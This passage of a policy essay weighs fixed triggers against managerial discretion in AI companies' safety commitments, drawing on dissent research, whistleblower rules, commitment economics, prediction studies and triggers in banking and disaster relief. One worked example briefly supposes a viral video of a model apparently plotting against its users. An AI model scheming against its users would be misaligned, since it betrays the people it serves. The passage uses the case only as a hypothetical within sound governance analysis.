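Dissent can endanger a person's career, so an organization might prefer to appoint a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the favored plan. Charles Schwenk statistically combined laboratory studies of this technique in a 1990 meta-analysis. He found that groups and individuals who heard a devil's advocate did better than those who received only an expert's recommendation. In a well-known 1986 experiment, David Schweiger and colleagues had teams of MBA students work on a business case. Teams that used a devil's advocate made better recommendations than teams that sought consensus, but the consensus teams were happier with their decisions and with each other.

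Assigned critics seem to stimulate thinking less than sincere ones. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared groups that included someone who really disagreed with the majority with groups that included a devil's advocate, who was known to be playing an assigned role. Some groups with a devil's advocate knew nothing about that person's own opinion, some knew it matched the assigned argument, and some knew it was the opposite. People produced more and better solutions with the sincere dissenter than with any of the three devil's advocates, even the one who believed the assigned argument.

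Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found something similar in 2002 with 201 employees and managers, a more realistic sample than students. They formed groups of three that either agreed from the start or included one member who really disagreed, and had some groups use a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking only for information that supported the option they preferred.

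These were short exercises among people who didn't depend on one another for promotion, so they probably understate how hard it is to keep disagreeing. But they suggest whom a company might invite to a meeting about an alarming pathogen test. Asking a loyal manager to argue that the result is real is better than nothing, but inviting the evaluator who already thinks so is likely to work better, if that person can speak without being punished.

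### Speaking up at AI companies

For years, people who left OpenAI had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that the company's exit papers barred departing staff from ever criticizing it, and that those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed and that the company had never taken back any such shares. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

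Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on June 4. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but that no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. They asked companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risk, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish people for going public if that process failed.

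Anthropic now promises part of this in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff can report possible breaches anonymously or by name, and they can choose who receives the report. The options include the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must receive the report. The company promises to investigate promptly, document what it finds, protect whoever made the report from retaliation, and update its board every quarter on all such reports. It also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public.

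Compared with the State Department's rules, Anthropic's offer anonymity and require correction of substantiated problems. But they set no deadline beyond "promptly" and provide no appeal. They also cover only reports that someone has broken the policy, whereas a diplomat can object that a policy is wrong. An Anthropic employee who thinks the policy is too weak has to use other means.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some of these protections legal force. Developers of frontier models may not retaliate against staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. The rule covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal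 channel, update the person who reported every month, and brief their officers and directors every quarter. The rule against retaliation leaves out many engineers who might notice a problem, although California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law.

In the United States, federal protection for whistleblowers depends on what they report. An employee of a listed company who reports securities fraud is protected, for example, but one who warns about a dangerous AI model that breaks no law may not be. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would cover reports that a company had failed to respond to a substantial danger from AI. In the European Union, the AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive, from August 2026, to people who report breaches of the act. The EU's AI Office opened a confidential reporting tool in November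 2025.

There is little public evidence of what happens when people use internal channels to raise concerns at AI companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that he had sent the board a memo about weak security and that the company had given him a warning for it. OpenAI later dismissed him, but said that raising concerns was not the reason. The change to OpenAI's exit terms is much better documented, but it followed a news story. Anthropic's quarterly updates go to its board, and the company says only that it "may" tell the public about a serious breach, so outsiders can't count the reports or check what happened to them.

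### What a published trigger gives a dissenter

Someone who disagrees with a superior's judgment can usually offer only their own judgment in response. This is also a legal problem for US federal employees, who get whistleblower protection for disclosing a bad policy only if its impropriety isn't "debatable among reasonable people", as Van Schooten and Schwellenbach explain. Most arguments about a surprising AI result are debatable. But suppose a company has published a rule that it will delay any model scoring above 80 on a certain test, and a model scores 85. An evaluator who objects to its release only has to prove that the company is breaking its rule, not that the model is dangerous.

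SB 53 strengthens this argument because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Skipping a response that the framework promises could therefore breach the act, which would protect staff who work on risk if they reported it. However, the promise has to be in the framework that the act covers. Anthropic says it handles laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, so the act doesn't necessarily enforce a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The promise must also be clear, or a dissenter who cites it will still have to argue about judgment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", and the company describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public goals, not hard commitments.

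A fixed trigger can also weaken a dissenter's case. Suppose the State Department had promised in early 2021 to begin evacuating Kabul when the Taliban captured a provincial capital. The first one fell on August 6, more than three weeks after the embassy's cable, so officials could have replied to the cable that the trigger had not been met. A trigger based on rural districts would have worked much better, since the Taliban held about half of the district centers by late July. The embassy staff could weigh all of these signs together without having to pick the right one in advance.

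Dissent may also expose a trigger that an organization has reached but not declared, though this can take a long time. The US government classes an accident as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, if it causes a death or more than $2 million in damage. NASA declared the 2024 Starliner flight a Type A mishap in February 2026, some 20 months after the flight, citing the capsule's loss of maneuverability and the cost. People who had felt shut out in 2024 helped to correct the record once an independent investigation team asked for their objections, but NASA didn't appoint that team until February 2025.

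Anthropic's policy gives employees a similar opening. The company must get an outside review of its risk report if the report covers a model above its threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. At least 200 employees see the full report, and the policy notes that they could raise concerns if they think the public version omits too much. Their concerns lead to a review only if the officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust that helps oversee the company agrees with them.

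The historian Hannah Gurman offers the most serious objection to relying on dissent. She argues that the State Department's channel did little for foreign policy but helped the people in charge by giving dissenters somewhere to complain other than the newspapers. In her 2011 study, quoted by Offenbach, she writes that it did more to "isolate, discipline, and contain dissent" than to advance dissenters' views. In its first instructions, the department stressed that dissent should stay in-house, at least initially, which supports her argument. Offenbach finds the argument convincing but notes that Gurman cites nothing from Nixon's presidential archives, so Nixon's role is unclear.

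The channel has often failed to contain dissent. The Syria memo and the Kabul cable leaked, as did a 2017 protest against President Trump's travel ban that about 1,000 employees signed. The Bosnia message also leaked, and the Congressional Research Service singles it out for its apparent effect on policy. That may support Gurman's argument, because publicity could have influenced policy when the channel alone did not.

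An AI company could likewise investigate an employee's report, conclude that the policy allowed the release, file its findings, inform the board and go ahead, all without breaking a promise. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the reviewers check whether it followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sound. NASA's practice of putting a disputed decision on hold makes a warning harder to set aside, because a manager who wants to proceed must openly accept the risk. But Hyde and colleagues complain that the mere threat of a formal dissent sometimes delays a program, and a company with a rival about to release would tolerate such delays even less.

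## When is it better to bind oneself in advance?

A manager who waives a safety rule may remember why the company adopted it and still think following it would be a mistake this time. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in central banking, where officials promise low inflation and later see advantages in allowing more. They have worked out when discretion undermines a decision-maker's own goals, and how to weigh that danger against the benefit of deciding later, with more information.

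### Good plans that come undone

Before 1977, discretion seemed better than rules. *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* recounts the argument that an official with discretion could always choose the good policy a rule would prescribe, and could also do something else when circumstances changed. Milton Friedman had defended rules partly because officials knew too little about the size and timing of their policies' effects, but better-informed officials might not need rules.

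Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that discretion can do harm even when officials understand the economy and want exactly what the public wants. Suppose a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, because the dams and levees to protect them would cost too much. It announces that it will never build dams or levees there. But if people build houses, protecting them becomes the government's best choice. People can foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the protection.

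The argument has four premises. Other people act before the institution does, and their choices depend on what they expect from it. They can predict its later choice at least roughly. Once they have acted, the institution's best choice is no longer the one it wanted them to expect. Nothing holds the institution to its earlier plan. If all four are true, choosing the best response at each moment can produce a worse result than following a fixed plan. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the plan that was best beforehand no longer looks best when the institution has to carry it out.

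Kydland and Prescott's main example was inflation. In their model,

*u* = *u*\* + *λ*(*x*ᵉ − *x*),

where *u* is unemployment, *u*\* is its natural rate, *x* is inflation, *x*ᵉ is the inflation people expected, and *λ* is a positive constant. Officials can push unemployment below *u*\* by creating more inflation than people expected. But people learn to expect this, so *x*ᵉ rises to match *x* and the last term disappears. The country ends up with higher inflation and the same unemployment it would have had with stable prices. This can happen, Kydland and Prescott stressed, without officials being shortsighted, "stupid or evil".

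The flood plain problem could also arise inside an AI company. Suppose the company promises to delay the release of any model that reaches a danger threshold until its safeguards are ready. The safeguards take six months to build, so managers have to start early, and the work takes engineers away from the product. If the managers expect the company to break its promise and release on schedule, they will keep the engineers on the product. Then, when the model reaches the threshold, there are no safeguards, building them would delay the release by six months, and releasing with some extra monitoring looks sensible. If the managers had believed the promise, the safeguards might have been ready and the delay short.

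Outsiders plan around such promises too. A rival deciding whether to slow down, or a government deciding whether to legislate, will consider what the company is likely to do under pressure. A promise alone won't persuade them if they can see the company will later want to break it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the background paper for their Nobel prize, calls this a credibility problem. It traces the central bank reforms of the 1990s to their work and says those reforms were "arguably" an important factor in the low and stable inflation that followed.

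Binding requires something that makes a change of mind slow, difficult or at least visible. Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. They also suggested that changes might take effect only after two years, and that institutions could make the rules hard to change except in emergencies. That exception would be a serious weakness in an AI policy, since a company could describe almost any surprise large enough to set off a trigger as an emergency. But without it, the company might be stuck for two years with a test that was no longer adequate for its models.

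### What the later decision-maker knows

Someone deciding how to respond after an AI surprise has evidence that the person who set the test's passing threshold a year earlier could only guess at. The later decision-maker can read the test transcripts, question the evaluators and perhaps find out that the test questions leaked.

Kydland and Prescott's argument allows for some of this, because a rule can be conditional on whatever officials observe, and a trigger is a conditional rule. So the case for discretion depends on information that nobody could have written into the condition, either because nobody foresaw it or because outsiders can't check it.

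Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule because legislators settle what it means before anyone drives, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard because a court works out what it means after someone has driven. Rules usually take more work to write, since legislators have to investigate in advance, while standards take more work each time somebody interprets or applies them. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often, and working out a detailed answer to a situation that may never arise is usually a waste.

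On cost alone, that favors triggers for the dangers companies test for in every new model, and discretion for more unusual surprises. But a court can take months to decide whether a driver went too fast, while a company with an alarming test result may have only days. And if a release could cause irreversible harm, a judgment made afterwards would come too late to prevent it.

A common complaint about rules is that they forbid harmless things and permit harmful ones. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes how much detail a law contains from when someone supplies that detail. A company could set a crude trigger, such as any score above 80, or a more detailed one, such as a score above 80 on questions written after it had collected the training data, confirmed by a second test. The detailed trigger deals with leaked questions without any discretion, provided someone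 thought of leaks beforehand.

Most contracts don't settle what the parties must do in every circumstance, because nobody can foresee them all. Economists call such contracts incomplete. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that it then matters a great deal who has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. If an AI policy lists triggers but names nobody to handle other surprises, whoever controls the release will in practice decide what to do about them.

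People can also bind themselves to the wrong thing. John's *When Commitment Fails* argues that people who misjudge their own weaknesses may choose commitments that harm them, and presents evidence that they often do. For example, someone who underestimates the temptation to spend might sign up for a savings plan whose penalty for missing a payment is too small to change their behavior. They then pay the penalty and still don't save. Similarly, an AI company that makes a public promise without expecting much pressure to break it could end up breaking it, which would damage the company's reputation without improving safety.

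### Temptation against private information

How much freedom to leave is a question economists can answer exactly in simple models. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, studied a person who expects to learn something useful before deciding how much to save, but who also expects to be tempted to overspend. They treat the person as two decision-makers with slightly different aims:

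earlier: *θU*(*c*) + *W*(*k*)

later: *θU*(*c*) + *βW*(*k*).

Here *c* is what the person spends now, *k* is what they keep for the future, and *U* and *W* measure the benefit of each. Only the later decision-maker learns *θ*, the size of the present need. The later decision-maker gives the future a weight *β* between 0 and 1, so 1 − *β* measures temptation.

If there is no temptation (*β* = 1), the person should keep every option. If an outsider could observe the person's level of need (*θ*), a contract could specify the right amount of saving for each level, and temptation would do no damage. The choice is difficult only when the person is tempted and also knows something nobody else can verify.

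Suppose the need can be either low (*θ*ₗ) or high (*θ*ₕ). Amador and colleagues show that the best arrangement removes the choice completely when

*β* ≤ *θ*ₗ / *θ*ₕ.

If the two levels are 0.8 and 1.2, the ratio is two-thirds. A person who gives the future less than two-thirds of its proper weight should be given no choice, because the options needed to separate a real need from an invented one would indulge temptation too much. If the levels are 0.4 and 1.6, the ratio is only a quarter. Knowing the true need is worth more in this case, so it makes sense to leave some freedom even to someone much more tempted.

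With many possible levels of need, the best arrangement always includes a minimum amount of saving. People who claim the most extreme needs must all save this same minimum, because a tempted person would otherwise spend more than even the greatest need could justify. Under some conditions the minimum is the only rule required, and people can save as much as they like above it. The equivalent for an AI company would be a minimum set of safeguards that it must apply once a test result reaches the threshold, with freedom to add more. A minimum guards against the temptation to do too little, so a government tempted to do too much after a frightening incident might instead need a ceiling on emergency measures.

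Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, reach a similar result for a central bank that knows more about the economy than the public does. The best rule caps inflation and leaves the bank free to choose any rate below the cap. The bank should have less discretion as time inconsistency becomes more severe relative to the importance of its private information, and none if time inconsistency is severe and the information unimportant. However, the form of the limits depends on the model. Fujiwara, in *The Optimal Degree of Monetary-Discretion in a New Keynesian Model*, finds that a central bank should face both an upper and a lower bound on inflation, and that the bounds should depend on what has happened before.

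Patrick Kehoe argued in an interview for the Minneapolis Fed's *The Veil of Discretion* that if the central bank has no special knowledge, society can simply tell it what to do. He also thought the bank should explain itself to Congress in detail whenever it missed a numerical target by more than a set amount. By the same reasoning, an AI company that wants discretion should be able to say what it expects to know later that it couldn't write into a threshold now. "The model might do something our tests weren't built to measure" is a much stronger answer than "the test questions might leak," because a trigger can allow for leaks.

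Applying these models to a company raises a problem. The earlier decision-maker in the savings model wants the right outcome and needs protection only from a later lapse. But if an AI model causes a disaster, much of the harm falls on people outside the company, so even a clear-headed company planning a year ahead may give that harm too little weight. Amador and colleagues suggest that their approach can cover such cases if a planner who considers everyone's welfare limits individuals who ignore their effects on others. A company that gives too little weight to outside harm has little reason to bind itself tightly enough, so the limit may have to come from a legislature.

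### A worked example

These ideas modify the earlier condition for acting, *p* × *H* > *C*. Someone tempted to avoid the cost of acting will act only when *β* × *p* × *H* > *C*. If *β* is a quarter, the cost of the safeguard feels four times as large as it is.

Suppose the harm (*H*) costs 100 and a safeguard that removes it (*C*) costs 10, so acting is justified when the probability of danger is above 0.10. Four equally likely kinds of case trip the company's test, and their probabilities of danger are 0.02, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.60. People who examine a case can tell which kind it is, but nobody could write the difference into the trigger, so the trigger requires the safeguard every time. The table gives the expected cost in each case, which is 10 if the company acts and 100 times the probability of danger if it doesn't.

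| How the company decides | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger: always act | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Unbiased judgment | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Judgment that feels the cost twofold | 2 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 9.25 |
| Judgment that feels the cost fourfold | 2 | 15 | 30 | 10 | 14.25 |

Unbiased judgment has an average cost 2 lower than the trigger's because it skips the safeguard in the one case that doesn't need it. If the safeguard's cost feels twice its real size, people act only above a probability of 0.20. They wrongly skip the second case too, but still do slightly better than the trigger. If the cost feels four times its real size, they act only above 0.40, skip the third case as well, and do much worse than the trigger. The trigger becomes the better choice when the cost feels three times its real size. If it feels more than six times its real size,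 people never act, and the average cost is 26.75.

A less accurate test changes the answer. Suppose the second case also has a probability of 0.02, so that half of the alarms are false. The average loss is now 6 for people with unbiased judgment and for people who feel the loss as twice its size, 11 for people who feel it as four times its size, and still 10 for the trigger. The trigger does much worse than people with a moderate bias and only slightly better than people with a strong one. Improving the test could therefore strengthen the case for binding more than making the promise stricter would.

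Now suppose that a surprise, such as a widely shared video of a model apparently plotting against its users, doesn't trip the test, and that the probability of danger is 0.01. The expected loss is 1 from waiting and 10 from a frightened response. A trigger helps here only if people treat the untripped test as a reason to wait, which most triggers don't require. But a firm rule to wait would be dangerous. If the test couldn't detect that kind of surprise, and the probability of danger were really 0.50, the expected loss from waiting would be 50.

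Nobody has measured how reluctant AI companies are to accept a delay, and pressure from competitors can increase that reluctance. So we can't use the example to determine whether a particular company is above or below the point where the trigger becomes the better choice. But the example does show that someone defending discretion has to establish both that people at the company can tell the cases apart and that they would still act on a probability of 0.30 when a release was at stake.

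### Formulas against experts

Psychologists have compared expert judgment with fixed procedures since the 1920s. They call it clinical prediction when an expert weighs the facts about a case informally, sometimes with colleagues, and mechanical prediction when a formula, table or simple count combines them. The psychologist Paul Meehl made the comparison famous in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*.

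*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes one of the earliest studies, which concerned 3,000 criminal offenders paroled in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 favorable factors each offender had, weighting them equally, and three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. The psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for every offender.

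Meehl found about 20 such comparisons by 1954. In every one, the statistical method did at least as well as the experts, although Meehl had at first scored one study for the experts. William Grove and colleagues later combined 136 studies of health and human behavior in a meta-analysis, reported in full in 2000. They counted a study as favoring one side only if the difference was at least roughly the gap between being right 50 percent and 60 percent of the time. Of the studies, 64 favored the mechanical method, 64 were about even, and 8 favored the experts.

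The experts usually had more information than the formula used, and they never had less. Their training and experience made little or no difference. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, a separate 2006 review of 67 studies of mental health practitioners, found that statistical methods were somewhat more accurate. The advantage is modest, since experts often tie with the formula, but it is consistent.

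These studies compared ways of combining facts, and a formula can use facts that only an expert can supply. In 1941, Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many of the items were psychiatrists' impressions, and Wittman set the weights by judgment. The scale correctly identified 90 percent of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatric staff identified 52 percent. The outcome ratings came from a staff meeting, which Grove and Meehl think probably favored the psychiatrists. An AI company could likewise ask biologists to rate a model's advice on a fixed scale and set a trigger based on the ratings, without asking those biologists whether to release the model.

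Grove and Meehl also answer the objection that many institutions have no formula to use. They suggest pooling local experts' judgments into a fixed procedure, which they expect would do as well as the experts' usual practice and probably somewhat better. AI companies write capability thresholds in a similar way, but the 136 studies weren't designed to test Grove and Meehl's prediction.

### Broken legs and unprecedented events

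Meehl supplied the best-known objection to following a formula blindly. Suppose a formula gives a 90 percent chance that a professor will go to the movies tonight, and then you learn that the professor has just broken a leg. You would be right to ignore the formula. It leaves out broken legs because they are too rare, but anyone can see that one makes the trip unlikely.

The example is persuasive because the fact is easy to check and few would dispute its effect. Most reasons for overriding a formula are weaker. In a 1989 review of the research, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that experts who are free to make exceptions find too many, and that their corrections are wrong more often than right. For an AI company, proof that the test questions were in the training data might count as a broken leg, but a senior manager's feeling that the model "isn't really that capable" would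 not.

Evidence about parolees and patients is harder to apply to an unprecedented AI capability. Researchers could check the Illinois count against thousands of known outcomes, but AI companies have no comparable record of dangerous model releases, so their thresholds are mostly earlier expert judgments. The studies don't show that an earlier judgment is better than a new one made with better information.

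It is also unclear which past cases a new model resembles. Statisticians call this the reference class problem, and Grove and Meehl accept that it is real. A new model may look safe if it is seen as the next in a line of chatbots, but dangerous if it is seen as the first system to pass a certain biology test. Someone has to choose the comparison before any formula can produce a probability.

A parole candidate in 1928 could do little to change the number of previous offenses on record, but a company that knows the passing score for a test can train its model in ways that affect the result, or stop testing once it gets a convenient answer. Kydland and Prescott made a similar point about economic policy, arguing that a relationship officials have measured may change once people adapt to a rule based on it. A test that worked well before could therefore become less accurate after a company adopts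 it as a trigger.

But a lack of precedent is a problem for experts too. Grove and Meehl ask the reader to imagine playing Russian roulette once, with a choice between a revolver holding one bullet and another holding five. The odds matter even though the event happens only once. When nobody knows the odds, a formula loses much of its advantage, but an expert who has never seen a comparable case or learned how one turned out doesn't gain one. Most of the psychiatrists and counselors in these studies also had little to gain from a particular answer. A company deciding whether to release its own model has a great deal to gain, so the research probably understates how far the company's judgment could go wrong.

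## How have triggers worked in banking, epidemics and disaster relief?

Bank supervisors, health agencies and relief organizations have used triggers for much longer than AI companies, and outside reviewers have examined several cases. The results vary widely. In July 2020, a trigger based on a river forecast got cash to poor families in Bangladesh days before a flood peaked. An international insurance scheme for pandemics paid nothing for an Ebola outbreak that killed more than 2,000 people.

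### Prompt corrective action in US banks

A bank's capital is roughly the value of what it owns minus what it owes, so capital absorbs losses before depositors do. If a regulator closes a failing bank while some capital remains, the bank's assets should cover its deposits. If the regulator waits until the capital is gone, the federal deposit insurance fund has to cover the shortfall. Regulators are tempted to wait because the bank might recover and they don't want to be blamed for closing it.

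Before 1991, US regulators had wide discretion over what to do about a weak bank. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, sampled 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991), the regulators' efforts didn't raise the bank's capital or fix the underlying problem. The regulators all preferred to work informally with banks.

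Congress responded later that year with a set of triggers called prompt corrective action, which sorts banks into five categories by capital. Under the thresholds that applied during the financial crisis, a bank was undercapitalized if its capital fell below 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets, or if it fell short on either of two narrower measures. It then had to produce a plan to restore its capital, and regulators had to take harsher steps as its capital fell further. Once a bank's tangible equity, its most solid form of capital, fell to 2 percent of total assets, regulators generally had to close the bank within 90 days. This last step was a presumptive trigger, because a regulator could choose another course only if it documented why that course would work better.

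The rules faced their first serious test when banks began failing in large numbers after 2007. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) traced the 569 banks that fell into the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and 223 were still short of capital or on the regulators' list of problem banks at the end of the period. Another 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund. Only 30 were open, had enough capital and were not on the problem list.

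Congress wanted the rules to keep most bank failures from costing the fund anything, but all 270 of these failures cost it money. The median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 percent for another 25 banks that failed without reaching the trigger. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO found that losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower at banks that had gone through the process, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

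That comparison can't show what would have happened without the rules, because the rules applied to both groups. Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the fund, told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds. They also said the 90-day deadline gives buyers time to inspect a failing bank, which leads to higher bids. The rules also helped state regulators close banks despite heavy pressure to hold off, as the theory of commitment predicts.

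The main weakness was the use of capital as the indicator. Capital falls only when a bank recognizes its losses, well after borrowers stop paying. At banks that later failed, bad loans rose from 0.7 percent of assets in early 2006 to 3.2 percent in late 2007, compared with a rise from 0.5 to 1 percent at healthy banks. Most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010, so bad loans gave more than a year's warning. Capital often gave very little, since nearly half of the banks spent no more than two quarters undercapitalized before they failed, and 40 percent of the 270 were already in one of the two worst categories when the rules first applied to them.

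Regulators knew about problems at most of these banks long before the trigger applied. GAO looked at 252 failed banks and found that regulators had put 82.5 percent of them on a watch list within two years of failure, with a median of 631 days' notice. Regulators were free to act on what they knew but often didn't. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure. For later failures the share fell to about 22 percent, so regulators became quicker as the crisis continued. This is poor evidence for either side of the argument about triggers, because the trigger was late and so were many of the regulators who had the discretion to act sooner.

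GAO recommended that regulators consider earlier triggers, based on signs such as bad loans or heavy lending to one sector. It accepted that a more sensitive trigger would catch more failing banks but also force some healthy ones through expensive interventions. Regulators raised the capital thresholds in 2013, but when GAO checked in June 2015, they had not added a trigger based on anything else.

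Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, at an estimated cost of $22.5 billion to the Deposit Insurance Fund. Both had strong capital measures in 2022, according to GAO's *After 2023 Bank Failures, Here's Our Roadmap*. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reports that examiners had identified concerns as early as 2018 but did not escalate them in time. The Federal Reserve's procedures for moving from a concern to an enforcement action often lacked measurable criteria, and GAO thinks this could have contributed to the delay at Silicon Valley Bank.

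GAO asked Congress to consider requiring triggers that don't depend on capital, but Congress had not acted by February 2026. In August 2026, two of the regulators, the OCC and FDIC, directed their examiners to focus on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Depending on how examiners read that instruction, they may have less room to act on poor management, which GAO considers an early sign of trouble.

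### The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility

Governments were slow to raise money during the 2014 Ebola crisis in West Africa. In 2016 the World Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility to get money to the poorest countries faster in the next outbreak. Its cash window paid out when a steering body of donor governments approved a request, while its insurance window, worth up to $425 million, paid out only when an outbreak met conditions fixed in advance. Investors supplied much of the insurance by buying bonds, and they lost some or all of their money if it paid out.

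For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these conditions:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since the start of the outbreak.
- There were at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the World Bank.
- At least two countries had 20 or more deaths each.
- Laboratories had confirmed more than 20 percent of the cases.
- Cases in the eligible countries were growing exponentially, according to calculations by an independent firm, AIR Worldwide.

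The insurance also covered Ebola, and its first big test was an outbreak that began in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo in August 2018. The World Bank formally monitored the outbreak to see whether it qualified. Deaths far exceeded the 250 required, but the Ebola terms also required at least 20 deaths in a second country, and only a handful of people died across the border in Uganda. The insurance never paid, because health workers had kept the outbreak almost entirely inside one country.

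The cash window's steering body did release money for this outbreak, $50 million in 2019, after releasing $11.4 million for a smaller one in Congo the year before. The facility used both discretion and a trigger for the same disease, and the discretionary window got money to the people fighting it. But the two windows had different purposes. The World Bank describes the insurance as protection against a worst case, and investors who stand to lose their money want conditions that nobody can dispute or bend. Looser conditions would probably have raised premiums.

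COVID-19 eventually met the conditions. In a report the World Bank dates to April 16, 2020, AIR Worldwide found that cases had grown fast enough in the two weeks from March 31 to April 13. On April 27 the steering body divided $195.84 million, the maximum for a coronavirus, among 64 countries, giving each between $1 million and $15 million. The countries had received all of the money by the end of September. Euromoney's *Poorest countries finally set to get World Bank pandemic bond funds* described a four-month wait since the start of the outbreak. The contract required much of that wait, since the 12-week condition alone, counted from December 31, ruled out any payment before March 24, however fast the virus spread.

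The World Bank points out that when the insurance paid, the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases, or 0.62 percent of the world's total. By that measure, the money arrived early for the countries that received it. This is a fair point, but reported cases depend on testing, and many of these countries could do little of it in April 2020. The payout also exceeded the $107.2 million that donors had paid in premiums. That is weak evidence that the insurance was good value when they bought it, because it paid out only after the worst pandemic in a century.

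The more basic fault was that the conditions for payment did not fit the purpose of the money. Funds for controlling an outbreak are most useful before it has killed hundreds of people and crossed a border, but the insurance required proof that both had happened. The World Bank did not renew the insurance when it expired in July 2020.

### Cash before the 2020 floods in Bangladesh

Relief agencies usually send help after a disaster, when they can see who needs it. In 2020 the United Nations tried paying families in northern Bangladesh before a flood. Its World Food Programme (WFP) agreed in advance on the trigger, the payment and the source of the money. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes how the arrangement worked and how it affected the families.

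WFP acted in two stages, using forecasts for a single gauging station on the Jamuna River. The readiness trigger, set to give 10 days' notice, was met on July 4, when the forecasts showed a more than 50% chance that the river would exceed a flow it reaches about once in five years. WFP then chose the areas most at risk and began telephoning families on existing aid lists to check their details, but released no money at this stage. The activation trigger required a forecast, with five days' notice, that the water would rise 0.85 meters above the government's danger level. The forecast reached that mark on July 11, and three days later WFP began sending each family 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks' food.

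On average, the money arrived a week before the flood peaked in each family's area. This was the fastest transfer in the UN emergency fund's history, according to Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP's anticipatory cash transfers*. After the previous severe flood, in 2019, cash from the same fund arrived 100 days after the peak.

Acting quickly also led WFP to leave people out. It had targeted 40,000 households and reached 38,000 by telephone, but paid only 23,434. In its hurry it had hired just one mobile-money company, bKash, and could not pay families without an active bKash account. Those families gave Pople and colleagues a comparison group. Ten to 12 weeks later, they surveyed about 9,000 households by telephone. WFP had selected three-quarters of these households for payment.

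The effects were modest but broad. Children in households that WFP had selected were more likely to have eaten three meals the day before (84 percent, against 80 percent in the comparison group). Respondents in the selected households rated their lives at about 2.4 out of 10, against 2.0 in the comparison group. The selected households were also more likely to have done something to prepare for the flood (59 percent against 53) and to have moved their livestock to safety (21 percent against 17), and they lost fewer animals.

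In a smaller survey five months after the flood, 29 percent of the comparison group recalled that an adult had gone a whole day without eating during the flood. Households selected for cash were 62 percent less likely to report this. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Dercon and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, put the reduction at 36 percent. Both versions found a reduction, but its size is uncertain.

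WFP did not assign the cash at random, so the groups may have differed in ways the survey missed. Families with active accounts had slightly more schooling, and nobody had measured income or savings before the flood. The results compare early cash with no cash, rather than with later cash, because WFP didn't pay a similar group just after the flood. Pople and colleagues found hints that each extra day of notice helped, but these were not statistically significant after correction for testing several outcomes. The best evidence that timing mattered is how people used the money, since some uses, such as moving goats to higher ground, only help before the water arrives.

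WFP acted on a forecast that could have been wrong, a risk that was easier to accept because a false alarm would have wasted little money. In the condition *p* × *H* > *C*, the cost of acting (*C*) is the money spent minus any good it does, and two weeks' food money does some good in a very poor household even without a flood. The forecasts for this river are also unusually accurate. Where forecasts are less accurate, or where the response does harm if no flood comes, an agency would need to be surer before it acted.

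### Pandemic phases and emergency declarations

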